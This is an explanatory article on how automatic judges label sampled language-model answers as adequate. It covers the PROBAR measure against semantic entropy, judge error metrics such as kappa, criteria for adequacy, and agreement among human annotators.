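# Classifiers that judge whether sampled language-model answers are adequate, and how reliable they are

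## Why sampled answers are judged one by one

An adequacy classifier takes a prompt and a language model's answer and automatically labels the answer adequate or inadequate. To measure how well a model handles a particular prompt, researchers sample many answers to it, have the classifier label each one, and calculate the share labeled adequate. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, named this share PROBAR, short for the probability that a model assigns to adequate responses. They proposed it as an alternative to semantic entropy, an earlier measure that depends only on how much the answers differ in meaning.

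### Where different answers come from

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampling procedure then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the procedure draws an end marker. With plain sampling, the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written p(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The network and the sampling procedure together define a probability distribution over all possible responses, and a sampled response is one random draw from it.

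Developers usually adjust the sampling procedure. Lowering the "temperature" moves probability towards tokens that were already likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Each adjustment changes the distribution and can change the share of adequate answers, so a measured adequacy rate describes a model with particular sampling settings. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) generates several answers to each benchmark prompt to estimate the probability of a correct one, and plots the results at different temperatures.

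Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling, so it produces a single answer, which can be unrepresentative. Suppose a model gives the first word "The" a probability of 0.6 and "Fruit" a probability of 0.4. "The" has two possible continuations, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and the answer always ends after "Fruit". Greedy decoding picks "The" and its likelier continuation, which together have a probability of 0.33, even though the answer "Fruit" has a probability of 0.4.

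Ilia and Aziz took the greedy response as the model's answer and used ten sampled responses as evidence of how far to trust it. The greedy response is a less natural choice to represent newer systems. Qwen, the team behind the Qwen3 models, tells users not to decode greedily when the model reasons at length before answering, because greedy decoding can then degrade performance and cause endless repetition. Greedy decoding also does not guarantee repeatable answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that commercial services return varying answers even at temperature 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors, or the number of requests they handle together, can change a response. Someone who uses a system with sampling switched on receives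 a random response, so their chance of getting an acceptable answer is the adequacy rate, the probability that a sampled response is adequate.

### Semantic entropy

The older way to learn from repeated answers is to measure their spread. Entropy measures it as −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each different answer. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. Entropy over raw text overstates the spread because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as two answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore computed entropy over meanings. Their method samples responses, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probability within each group and takes the entropy of the totals. Two responses belong in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. A small model trained to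 recognise entailment decides this, and its decisions matched hand labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with the capital of France. If "Paris", "Rome" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 with or without grouping. If the answers with those probabilities are instead "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", grouping the first two lowers the entropy to 0.33.

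Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that needs only counts. It estimates the probability of a meaning as the share of sampled responses that express it. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answered a multiple-choice question five times, with D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 1.922 bits, or 1.33 in the natural-logarithm units used above. Because the entropy was high, the question was passed to a larger model, which gave the correct answer, B.

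Judging sampled answers one by one is a case of selective prediction, in which a system accepts a model's answer only when a confidence measure is high enough. Researchers often score such measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy over token sequences.

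### Where the spread of answers misleads

Ilia and Aziz illustrate their objection with the question "What is a date?", where "date" can mean, among other things, a fruit, a day in the calendar or a romantic meeting. They imagine two models whose answers spread evenly over the same number of meanings. The first model's answers are all adequate, while some of the second's are wrong, yet both models have the highest possible semantic entropy for that number of meanings. A third model repeats the same nonsense in most samples, so its semantic entropy is low, which a user would take as a sign of reliability.

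Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so replacing a true answer with a false one throughout a group would not change the entropy.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Illusion of Certainty* that a more elaborate formula would not help. Let p be a model's distribution over K possible meanings, and let p* be the true distribution of correct answers. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which grows as p gives too little probability to answers that are likely under p*. If p* equals p, the error is zero. If the only correct answer is the meaning to which the model gave the least probability, that probability is at most 1/K and the error is at least log K. Both cases are possible for the same p, so nothing computed from p alone can distinguish them. For questions with exactly one right answer, however, high entropy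 does imply a large error, because a flat distribution gives little probability to any single answer.

Their experiments on six models fit the theory. On trivia questions with one answer, semantic entropy ranked questions by the model's error with a score of 0.73 to 0.91, which can be read like AUROC. On two sets of questions with several answers, the score was 0.52 to 0.67. However, measuring error against p* is stricter than judging adequacy. If a model always answered "metformin" when asked to name a medication for type 2 diabetes, it would score badly against a p* that includes other drugs, even though all its answers would be adequate.

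Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, come closer to measuring adequacy, because they accept any valid answer as correct. They wrote 539 questions in two versions, one with a single right answer and one with several. Across five models, including GPT-4.1, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the first version and 0.429 on the second, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is a perfect ordering of answers by quality. The scores of all 16 measures they tested fell. If a question has N equally good answers, a model that knows them all may give each a probability of 1/N, and the measure counts that spread as ignorance. Semantic entropy is still fairly useful on such questions, since 0.429 is well above random.

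Studies disagree on how well uncertainty predicts errors when questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that error rates follow uncertainty closely on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They also cite a contrary result from Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that entropy and consistency stayed reliable on questions with several answers. A difference in tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. Tomov and colleagues point out that Yang and colleagues asked models to give all the valid answers at once. A complete list can stay the same from sample to sample when single answers would vary.

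Underspecified questions can also produce low measured uncertainty, as Goloburda and colleagues found when they removed essential context from their questions. The models mostly settled on one reading and answered it. Goloburda and colleagues counted these answers as wrong, since the model should have asked for clarification. Ilia and Aziz instead count an answer to any plausible reading as adequate, so researchers have to choose a criterion for adequacy before they measure.

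A model can also repeat the same error across samples. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applies semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Wrong answers had a mean semantic entropy of 0.115 and right ones 0.060, but using entropy to tell them apart gave an AUROC of only 0.58. This is consistent with Farquhar and colleagues, who limited their claim to arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that this whole family of methods consists of clustering algorithms, which measure whether a model's outputs agree with each other and carry no information about whether they agree with the facts.

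### The judge and PROBAR

To find out whether a spread of answers is harmless, somebody or something has to assess the answers themselves. Ilia and Aziz describe this assessor as a function a, the judge, which maps a prompt x and a response y to one of two values, adequate or inadequate. A person can fill the role, and so can a purpose-trained classifier or a language model with suitable instructions; the automatic judges serve as approximations to the person. For N sampled responses,

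PROBAR(x) = (number of responses judged adequate) / N.

Here are ten invented responses to "What is a date?", grouped by meaning.

| Meaning | Sampled responses | Number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "The fruit of a palm"; "A sweet brown fruit"; "A fruit, often dried" | 3 | adequate |
| Romantic meeting | "An evening out with someone you like"; "A romantic meeting"; "When a couple go out together" | 3 | adequate |
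| Calendar day | "A day of the month"; "A particular day, such as 4 July" | 2 | adequate |
| Bird | "A small wading bird" | 1 | inadequate |
| Weight | "An old unit of weight" | 1 | inadequate |

The judge accepts eight of the ten, so PROBAR is 0.8. The count-based semantic entropy is −(2 × 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.50, and the maximum for five meanings is ln 5 = 1.61. Ilia and Aziz turn semantic entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1, giving about 0.07 here. The model therefore appears fairly dependable on this prompt under PROBAR but very undependable under the confidence score. If all ten responses described the wading bird, semantic entropy would be 0, the confidence score would be at its highest, and PROBAR would be 0.

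The two numbers can also be useful together. Ilia and Aziz suggest that when semantic entropy is high, a high PROBAR may indicate an open question that the model handles well, while a low PROBAR may indicate one it lacks the knowledge to answer. How well PROBAR predicts correct answers in practice depends heavily on the classifier.

PROBAR estimates the adequacy rate, and two kinds of error affect the estimate. One is sampling error, which comes from chance in which answers are drawn. If the true rate is 0.8, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 0.13, with ten samples and 0.04 with a hundred. Ilia and Aziz found that five samples gave results reasonably similar to those from ten, but they were using PROBAR to rank prompts, which requires less precision than stating a rate.

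The other error comes from the judge, and more sampling does not reduce it. A classifier that rejected every answer about romantic meetings would give 0.5 for the ten responses above, and would make the same mistake on ten thousand. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem in uncertainty research in general, where the labels used to test measures on open-ended questions often come from automatic judges that are themselves unreliable. When researchers assess adequacy instead of spread, they need to know how often the judge is right rather than how far answers differ, and they can at least measure that by comparing its judgments with people's.

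### Measuring the judge

The usual check is to compare the classifier's verdicts with human labels for the same set of responses, called the labelled sample. Each response falls into one of four cells, depending on its verdict and its human label. The counts below are invented.

| | Human: adequate | Human: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts | 48 | 10 (false acceptances) | 58 |
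| Classifier rejects | 12 (false rejections) | 30 | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A false acceptance is a lenient error, and a false rejection is a strict one. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of adequate responses that the classifier accepts (48/60 = 0.80). Specificity is the share of inadequate responses that it rejects (30/40 = 0.75). Precision is the share of accepted responses that are adequate (48/58 = 0.83).

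F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, here 2 × 0.83 × 0.80 / (0.83 + 0.80) = 0.81. Ilia and Aziz used it to choose among their candidate classifiers. F1 does not count the 30 correct rejections, so a program that accepted all 100 responses would have a precision of 0.60, a sensitivity of 1 and an F1 of 0.75, not far below the classifier's 0.81.

Cohen's kappa guards against this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. In the table the two judges agree on 78 responses out of 100. People accept 60% and the classifier accepts 58%. If the two decided independently at those rates, they would both accept 0.60 × 0.58 = 0.348 of the responses and both reject 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168, an expected agreement of 0.516. Kappa is the agreement gained beyond chance as a share of the most that anyone could gain:

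κ = (0.78 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.55.

The program that accepts every answer has a kappa of 0. Kappa is the same whichever judge is taken as the reference, so researchers can also use it to compare two human annotators when neither is assumed to be more accurate.

Several of these numbers depend on how common adequate responses are. Suppose the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, judges 100 responses from a weaker model, and only 20 of them are adequate. It accepts 16 of those 20 and wrongly accepts 20 of the other 80.

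| Measure | 60 of 100 adequate | 20 of 100 adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Share the classifier accepts | 0.58 | 0.36 |

For the stronger model, the lenient and strict errors nearly cancel, so the classifier's estimate of 0.58 is close to the true 0.60 even though 22 of its verdicts are wrong. For the weaker model, the classifier's estimate is 0.36, while the true value is 0.20.

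## Deciding what counts as an adequate answer

Sensitivity, specificity and kappa all compare a classifier with human labels, and people can only label consistently if they know what counts as adequate. A stricter or looser criterion changes the adequacy rate even when the answers stay the same. Ilia and Aziz used a different criterion for each of their three tasks. In reading comprehension, an answer had to be plausible given a passage. For general-knowledge questions, it had to be plausible according to the classifier's own training data. In next-word prediction, the text only had to stay grammatical and comprehensible. They add that another application might also require answers to be free of toxic language.

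### Four standards

Researchers often conflate four standards: whether a response matches a reference answer, whether a given text supports it, whether it is true, and whether it is a plausible answer under some reading of the question. An example from Abg-COQA, a dataset of conversations about short passages that contain ambiguous questions, shows how these differ. Angie goes to the library with her mother, who finds a large red book in the reading room and then a green book in the Mystery section. After the conversation establishes that the mother found "the book", the next question is "What colour was it?" The dataset lists three plausible answers: red, green, and the clarifying question "Do you mean the first book?"

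Suppose that only "Green" had been stored as the reference answer.

| Response | Matches the reference | Passage supports it | True in the world | Plausible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Green" | yes | yes | no fact outside the story | yes |
| "Red" | no | yes | no fact outside the story | yes |
| "Do you mean the first book?" | no | makes no claim | makes no claim | yes |
| "Blue" (the colour of a chair) | no | no | no fact outside the story | no |
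| "Library books come in many colours" | no | no | yes | no |

Matching a reference is the easiest standard to apply, but it excludes every good answer missing from the reference list. An answer can be supported by a text and still be false, for example when the text gives the wrong date. It can also be true without answering the question. Plausibility suits open questions best, but people must then decide which interpretations are reasonable.

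The choice also affects automatic judges. Ilia and Aziz asked Mistral models of three sizes whether an answer was "supported by" the passage and, separately, whether it was "plausible given" the passage. With the two larger judges, "plausible given" raised sensitivity and lowered precision on answers from all four models tested. In one case, sensitivity rose from 0.70 to 0.80 while precision fell from 0.79 to 0.76. The smallest judge lost sensitivity, so looser wording does not reliably make a judge more lenient.

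### Equivalence to a reference answer

If researchers have a reference answer, they need a rule for deciding when a differently worded answer is as good. Counting shared words is a poor rule. For a question about how the complexity classes NP and co-NP are related, the reference answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 out of 1 on word overlap.

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, proposed a definition based on information instead. Given a question and its context, a candidate answer is good in place of the reference if it meets two conditions:

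- It contains at least the same relevant information as the reference and omits none of it.
- It adds no misleading information and no excessive superfluous information.

One answer can sometimes replace another even though the reverse would lose information. Suppose the question is why Warsaw has so many plant species, and the reference answer is "location". A system's reply that the city lies on the border of several big floral regions can replace "location", but "location" can't replace that reply without losing information. Whether one answer can replace another also depends on the question. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question is what types of teachers are retiring the most, but it might not be if the question is about schools.

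To apply the definition, Bulian and colleagues showed raters the question, a Wikipedia passage, the reference and the candidate, and asked up to four yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the candidate a completely different answer?
2. Would it tell someone asking the question at least as much as the reference, with nothing important left out and nothing misleading or superfluous added?
3. Does it remove important information?
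4. Does it add misleading or excessive superfluous information?

Raters stopped after answering "yes" to question 1 or 2. A candidate counted as equivalent only if they answered "no" to question 1 and "yes" to question 2, so the last two questions served to record why a candidate failed.

In early rounds, question 2 was much shorter: "Can the second answer be used in place of the first answer?" The exact definition was in the general instructions, and raters were often confused about the details. Bulian and colleagues had more success when they moved the precise wording into the question. They also avoided the word "equivalence" in the task because raters might interpret it differently.

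The resulting dataset has 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples. Raters accepted 55% of the candidates that did not exactly match a reference. When an example had several ratings, two picked at random agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does but allows any number of raters, was 0.84. Researchers customarily look for a value above 0.8.

These figures come from a favourable case, in which the answers were short phrases that systems had copied from a passage the raters could see, and the repeated ratings were mostly of answers from a single strong system. The definition also excludes some adequate answers. If "Green" is the only reference, a rater who follows the definition has to reject "Red" because the two are not equivalent, even though "Red" is a plausible answer about Angie's mother.

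### Seven labels that collapse to two

Ilia and Aziz started from plausibility, but had annotators choose among seven labels instead of answering yes or no. The annotators saw the passage, the question, the listed plausible answers and one response. The counts in the last column are invented.

| Label | Binary verdict | Ten invented responses |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to answer | inadequate | 1 |
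| Wrong | inadequate | 2 |
| Fully matches one plausible answer | adequate | 4 |
| Partly matches one plausible answer | adequate | 2 |
| Several plausible answers found | adequate | 0 |
| All plausible answers found | adequate | 0 |
| Plausible but not in the references | adequate | 1 |

Seven of the ten responses are adequate under this scheme, so PROBAR is 0.7. If partial matches counted as inadequate, it would be 0.5. If researchers left the refusal out of the total, it would be 7/9, or 0.78. Researchers who keep the detailed labels can calculate all three values without relabelling the responses.

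The scheme's "partly matches" label covers both responses that contain only part of the reference and responses that contain all of it plus something extra, but a stricter user may want to reject one kind and keep the other. The scheme also has no agreement figure to compare with Bulian and colleagues' 0.84, because only one of the two authors labelled each item.

### Borderline answers

Refusals are the most common difficulty. If they count as inadequate, a model that admits ignorance scores no better than one that invents an answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, gives refusals a third grade, "not attempted". Researchers then have to choose whether to measure accuracy over all questions or only over those attempted. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and refuses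 the other 50, the two figures are 0.40 and 0.80. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) notes that the first rewards guessing and the second rewards hedging. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the question set, follows the original in reporting the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.53 in this example.

Sometimes a refusal is the best answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, include questions such as who will be president of the United States in 2075, and count abstaining as correct. They also accept replies that offer partial information without committing to an answer. A human annotator and their automatic judge agreed on 84 of 100 replies to such questions. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labelled the reply an abstention and the annotator did not.

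Goloburda and colleagues mark any answer to an underspecified question as wrong, even if the reply also asks for clarification. For the library question, this rule would accept only "Do you mean the first book?" and reject both "Red" and "Green". The rule suits a system that can talk to its user, but it would reject every useful response from a system that can reply only once.

It can also be hard to tell whether a reply is a refusal. Haas and colleagues ran the SimpleQA grader ten times on each response and read those whose grades varied most. One question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer was 7, and the response was that the show does not state the exact number but makes clear it was a long time. That reads like a cautious refusal, but if the reference is right, it may also be a false claim about the show.

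A grader with a vague category for refusals tends to overuse it. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart, reports that the original instructions allowed the grader to mark false refusals, irrelevant answers and garbled text as "not attempted" instead of "incorrect". After its developers added an example of each to the instructions, the grader's agreement with human experts on which of the two grades applied rose from 75.27% to 97.58% on one model's outputs.

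Existing rules differ on incomplete answers. Ilia and Aziz accept a partial match, while the grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) mark an incomplete answer as incorrect. Accepting partial matches can let wrong answers through. Bulian and colleagues give the example of a question about what is typical of southern California's weather besides sunshine. The reference answer is "infrequent rain", and the candidate "rain" matches half of it but means nearly the opposite. Rejecting every incomplete answer is too harsh when the question did not ask for a full list. Goloburda and colleagues make the rule depend on the question, so a model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War needs to give only one.

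The opposite problem is a response that offers several candidate answers. If one right candidate were enough, a model could do well by listing every colour in the passage. Goloburda and colleagues therefore mark "X or Y" as incorrect when the question has one right answer, unless X and Y are both right. When several answers are valid, one wrong item makes the whole response incorrect. The same rule works for the library question, where "red or green" should pass and "red or blue" should fail. However, a model that gives a right answer loses credit if it also honestly mentions a wrong alternative.

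Quiz organisers have long had to judge answers that are right but too general. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts seven correctness rules from quiz competitions. Under these rules, "Europe" is not specific enough if the reference answer for the Eiffel Tower's location is "France". But a more general answer can sometimes be accepted. A clue on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* asked for a fibre-optic instrument that a surgeon could use to look inside a patient, and the show first ruled a contestant wrong for saying "endoscope" instead of the more specific "laparoscope". *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) recounts how an advocate for the contestants appealed to a panel of judges, who accepted the answer because an endoscope met everything in the clue.

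*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) ranks the acceptable answers to each question from most to least specific and counts a match with any of them as accurate. It scores informativeness separately as exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the position of the matched answer and λ sets how fast the score falls. With λ = 0.5, the first three answers score 1, 0.61 and 0.37. These scores keep more information than a yes-or-no judgment, but their average is not the probability of getting an adequate answer.

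Numerical answers need a stated tolerance for the same reason. Under the SimpleQA instructions, if the reference answer is 120k, then 115k and 124k are correct, 113k is incorrect, and "around 100k" counts as not attempted. When Haas and colleagues replaced this general rule with a range for each question, written into the reference answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4%.

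A right answer may also come with a false detail. Li and colleagues allow extra information that does not contradict the answer, but they and *Cortex* both reject answers that add a false claim. This protects users from false details but makes longer answers more likely to be rejected. If each of five extra details has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 77%. The judge also has to check details that the reference answer does not cover. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues found that BEM, the classifier they trained on their ratings, generally accepted answers that were more specific than the reference, though the extra details in such answers can be invented.

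Some answers are correct only for a time. Bulian and colleagues point out that "February 2022" and "4 months ago" were equivalent answers to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022. They suggest recording when and where people made each judgement. Without a date, the labels in a sample gradually become inaccurate as the world changes. Researchers also have to choose which date applies. Judging by today's facts shows whether a user would get a correct answer now, but it penalises a model for not knowing about events after its training. Ilia and Aziz, for general knowledge, asked whether an answer was plausible according to the classifier's training data, which in effect leaves the choice of date to whoever trained the classifier.

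Finally, a model may misread the question. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used a classifier to sort models' replies to questions about their own behaviour into fixed categories, such as seeking extra resources, declining them or hedging. Some replies treated the question as being about the user's situation, but the classifier still put them into one of these categories. When Kaplan excluded these replies, the main findings held, but three small effects that had been narrowly statistically significant no longer were. A separate label for misread questions would keep such replies out of the other categories. *The FACTS Leaderboard* handles a related problem with an "unknown" grade, used when the grader cannot determine whether a response agrees with the reference.

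A misreading is different from an unexpected but reasonable reading. The answer "Blue" would be correct if "it" meant the chair Angie sat in, but that reading is not plausible because the conversation had just mentioned the book.

### A written criterion

The following wording is for short answers to questions. It takes plausibility as the main standard and adds support or truth as a condition.

A response is adequate if it answers the question under at least one reading that the prompt makes plausible, whether or not it matches a reference answer. If there is a passage, it must support the answer; otherwise, the answer must be true on the date at the top of the labeling sheet. The response must give as many items as the question asks for, and it is inadequate if any item or alternative it offers is wrong. A more general answer is adequate if it meets every condition in the question, and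 a numerical answer must fall within the range given with the question. A right answer is inadequate if it comes with a false detail that could mislead the person asking. A request for clarification is adequate only if plausible readings lead to different answers. Refusals and replies to an implausible reading each get their own label, and both count as inadequate, except that a refusal is adequate when the question has no answer.

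## Collecting human labels and reading their disagreement

Two people sometimes label the same answer differently, even with a written criterion. Because those labels are the standard for a classifier, it matters how researchers collect them and handle disagreement between annotators.

### How researchers collect labels

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected human labels for short factual answers. They drew 301 questions at random from a standard test set and gathered the distinct answers of 12 systems, 1,490 in all. Two of the authors judged whether each answer was correct. They saw only the question and the answer, not which system had written it or whether it was one of the test set's reference answers, and they could search the web for evidence. A third annotator judged the answers on which the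 first two disagreed, and the majority decided.

Other researchers make different choices, starting with who labels the answers. Authors know their own criterion well, but they have a stake in the results. For specialist subjects, researchers often turn to professionals. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues had ten physicians grade five models' short answers to questions from medical students' flashcards. For *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), seven licensed Korean lawyers worked in two groups, which labelled the same answers and were not allowed to communicate. Good evidence can partly replace expertise. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the paper's authors graded a model's answers to legal questions using the official answer and the relevant documents.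 They reached a kappa of 0.88, and the paper argues that the task did not require specialist legal knowledge.

Showing annotators a reference answer saves them time, and Philipp and colleagues did so "as guidance". It can also lead them to judge whether an answer matches the reference, which is a stricter test than adequacy. Kamalloo and colleagues avoided this by hiding the references, but then annotators have to do their own research, and two people may find different web pages.

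Hiding the model's name stops annotators from favouring a system they expect to do well, although a distinctive style can still reveal which model wrote an answer. If researchers also plan to test an automatic judge, they should hide its verdicts too. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) withheld the model names and the judge's verdicts from its five expert annotators and shuffled the items.

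The number of labels per answer depends mostly on budget. Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians grade the answers to 200 questions and only two grade the answers to each of another 3,600. The tenth physician graded an answer when those two did not produce a majority. This took about 46,000 labels plus the tie-breakers, instead of the 190,000 needed for all ten to grade everything. The 200 shared questions show how much physicians disagree, while the other 3,600 provide a large labelled sample. The physicians worked independently, without discussing answers or practising together first. They could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and the majority was then taken over the remaining labels.

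Finally, researchers have to choose which answers to label. Huang and colleagues took 15 items from each of nine models, spread evenly over the automatic judge's verdicts. Philipp and colleagues drew four-fifths of their questions from those where no model had reproduced the reference word for word. Both methods include more of the rare or difficult cases than a random draw would, so the agreement rate on these samples may differ from the rate on a model's everyday output.

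### How often annotators disagree

Kamalloo and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 202 of the 1,490 answers, or 13.6%. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that allows more than two annotators, was 0.73. Most of the disagreements came from three kinds of question:

- Ambiguous questions, such as "what is the corporate tax rate in great britain".
- Questions whose answer is a list, such as "who dies in the lost city of z", where an annotator has to decide whether one name is enough.
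- Questions whose answer changes over time, such as one about the latest series of *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*.

When two annotators disagree on 13.6% of answers, the third annotator's decisions can change the final share of adequate answers by up to 13.6 percentage points. If the first two had agreed that 50% of the answers were adequate, for example, the final share could be anywhere from 50% to 63.6%.

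Agreement can be much lower on a graded scale. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented situations in which a government restricts a right. Two graduate students scored 100 of the responses from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). They gave the same score to 56% of the responses and were within one point of each other on 95%, with a kappa of 0.43. For GPT-4o, they gave the same score to only 2 of 11 responses (18%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%). That was the lowest agreement for any of the six models, but one of six small groups is likely to look bad by chance.

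In a separate test, Samway and colleagues had four graduate students give their own views on 20 of the situations. Pairs of students chose the same score 21% of the time. One student never chose "strongly endorse", while another chose it for 8 of the 20. Better instructions would not remove this disagreement, because the students were reporting their opinions. Agreement was higher in the first test, which was about what position a text takes, because that question has a more definite answer.

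The table compares these figures with others, including those from *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for which three of its authors scored 100 pieces of open-ended text.

| Study | Annotators | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Case Law* | 2 authors | legal answers, official answer shown | kappa 0.88 |
| Huang and colleagues | 5 researchers | whether a proposed scientific law meets each item of a rubric | kappa 0.82 to 0.91 between pairs |
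| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | 3 authors | overall validity of open-ended text, 1 to 10 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.76 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | 2 authors | short factual answers, no reference shown | 86.4%; Fleiss' kappa 0.73 |
| Philipp and colleagues | 10 physicians | short clinical answers, reference shown | mean kappa 0.61 between pairs |
| Samway and colleagues | 2 graduate students | position taken by a response, 1 to 5 | 56%; kappa 0.43 |

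The coefficients have different formulas and the tasks have different scales, so small differences between rows mean little. The two highest rows come from tasks with an official answer or an explicit rubric, but the physicians' figure shows that such a reference does not guarantee high agreement.

### Experts and long answers

Longer answers give annotators more to disagree about, and even experts disagree. HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating medical AI in which physicians decide whether a response to a health conversation meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The decisions covered 29,511 cases, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them, even though each decision concerned a single criterion and not the whole response.

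A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians do not explain the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between the criteria they were applying accounted for 15.8% of the variance. The remaining 81.8% came from how particular physicians judged particular responses, including any inconsistency from one occasion to the next. The physicians' specialties did not help predict disagreement either, though Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer the specialties from the cases each physician had graded.

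Agreement also varies a lot between medical tasks. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians agreed with each other 67% of the time on one set of diagnostic cases and 95% on a set of patient-management cases. The physician agreement rate from one task is therefore a poor benchmark for a new one.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners, given the official grading rules and a model answer, graded the same 15 essay answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 overall. It was 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions but −0.34 on the five answers to the third, which means that the examiners agreed less on that question than chance would predict.

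The examiners disagreed because of a gap in the marking rules. Some candidates reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority without citing the section of the law that decides the matter. The rules allow 7 or 8 points for a correct answer with good reasoning and at most 1 if the reasoning is unusable, but they do not specify which applies when the decisive section is missing. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points, while the third gave 1 or 2. Three examiners and one problematic question are too few to show how common such gaps are.

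### Why kappa depends on how many answers are adequate

Researchers often use kappa to decide whether their labels are good enough, but kappa between two people depends on the mix of adequate and inadequate answers, just as it does between a classifier and people. Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 answers. Each accepts half the answers in the first column below and 90% in the second.

| | Half accepted | 90% accepted |
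|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 85 |
| Only the first accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 45 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the second column, the annotators would agree on 82% of the answers by chance, which leaves little room for improvement.

The same effect appears in real data. In Philipp and colleagues' study, physicians agreed on 89.1% of answers from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and 82.9% of answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B, yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.618 compared with 0.656). These figures imply that chance agreement was about 0.71 for the small model, which got most answers wrong, and 0.50 for the larger one.

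The mix of labels also explains part of the gap between Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators and the HealthBench physicians. The HealthBench labels were 77% positive, so a disagreement rate of 22.5% would give a kappa of about 0.36 if every case had exactly two graders, as 94% did. Evenly balanced labels would raise that kappa to 0.55. Kamalloo and colleagues' disagreement rate gives their kappa of 0.73 when the labels are almost evenly balanced.

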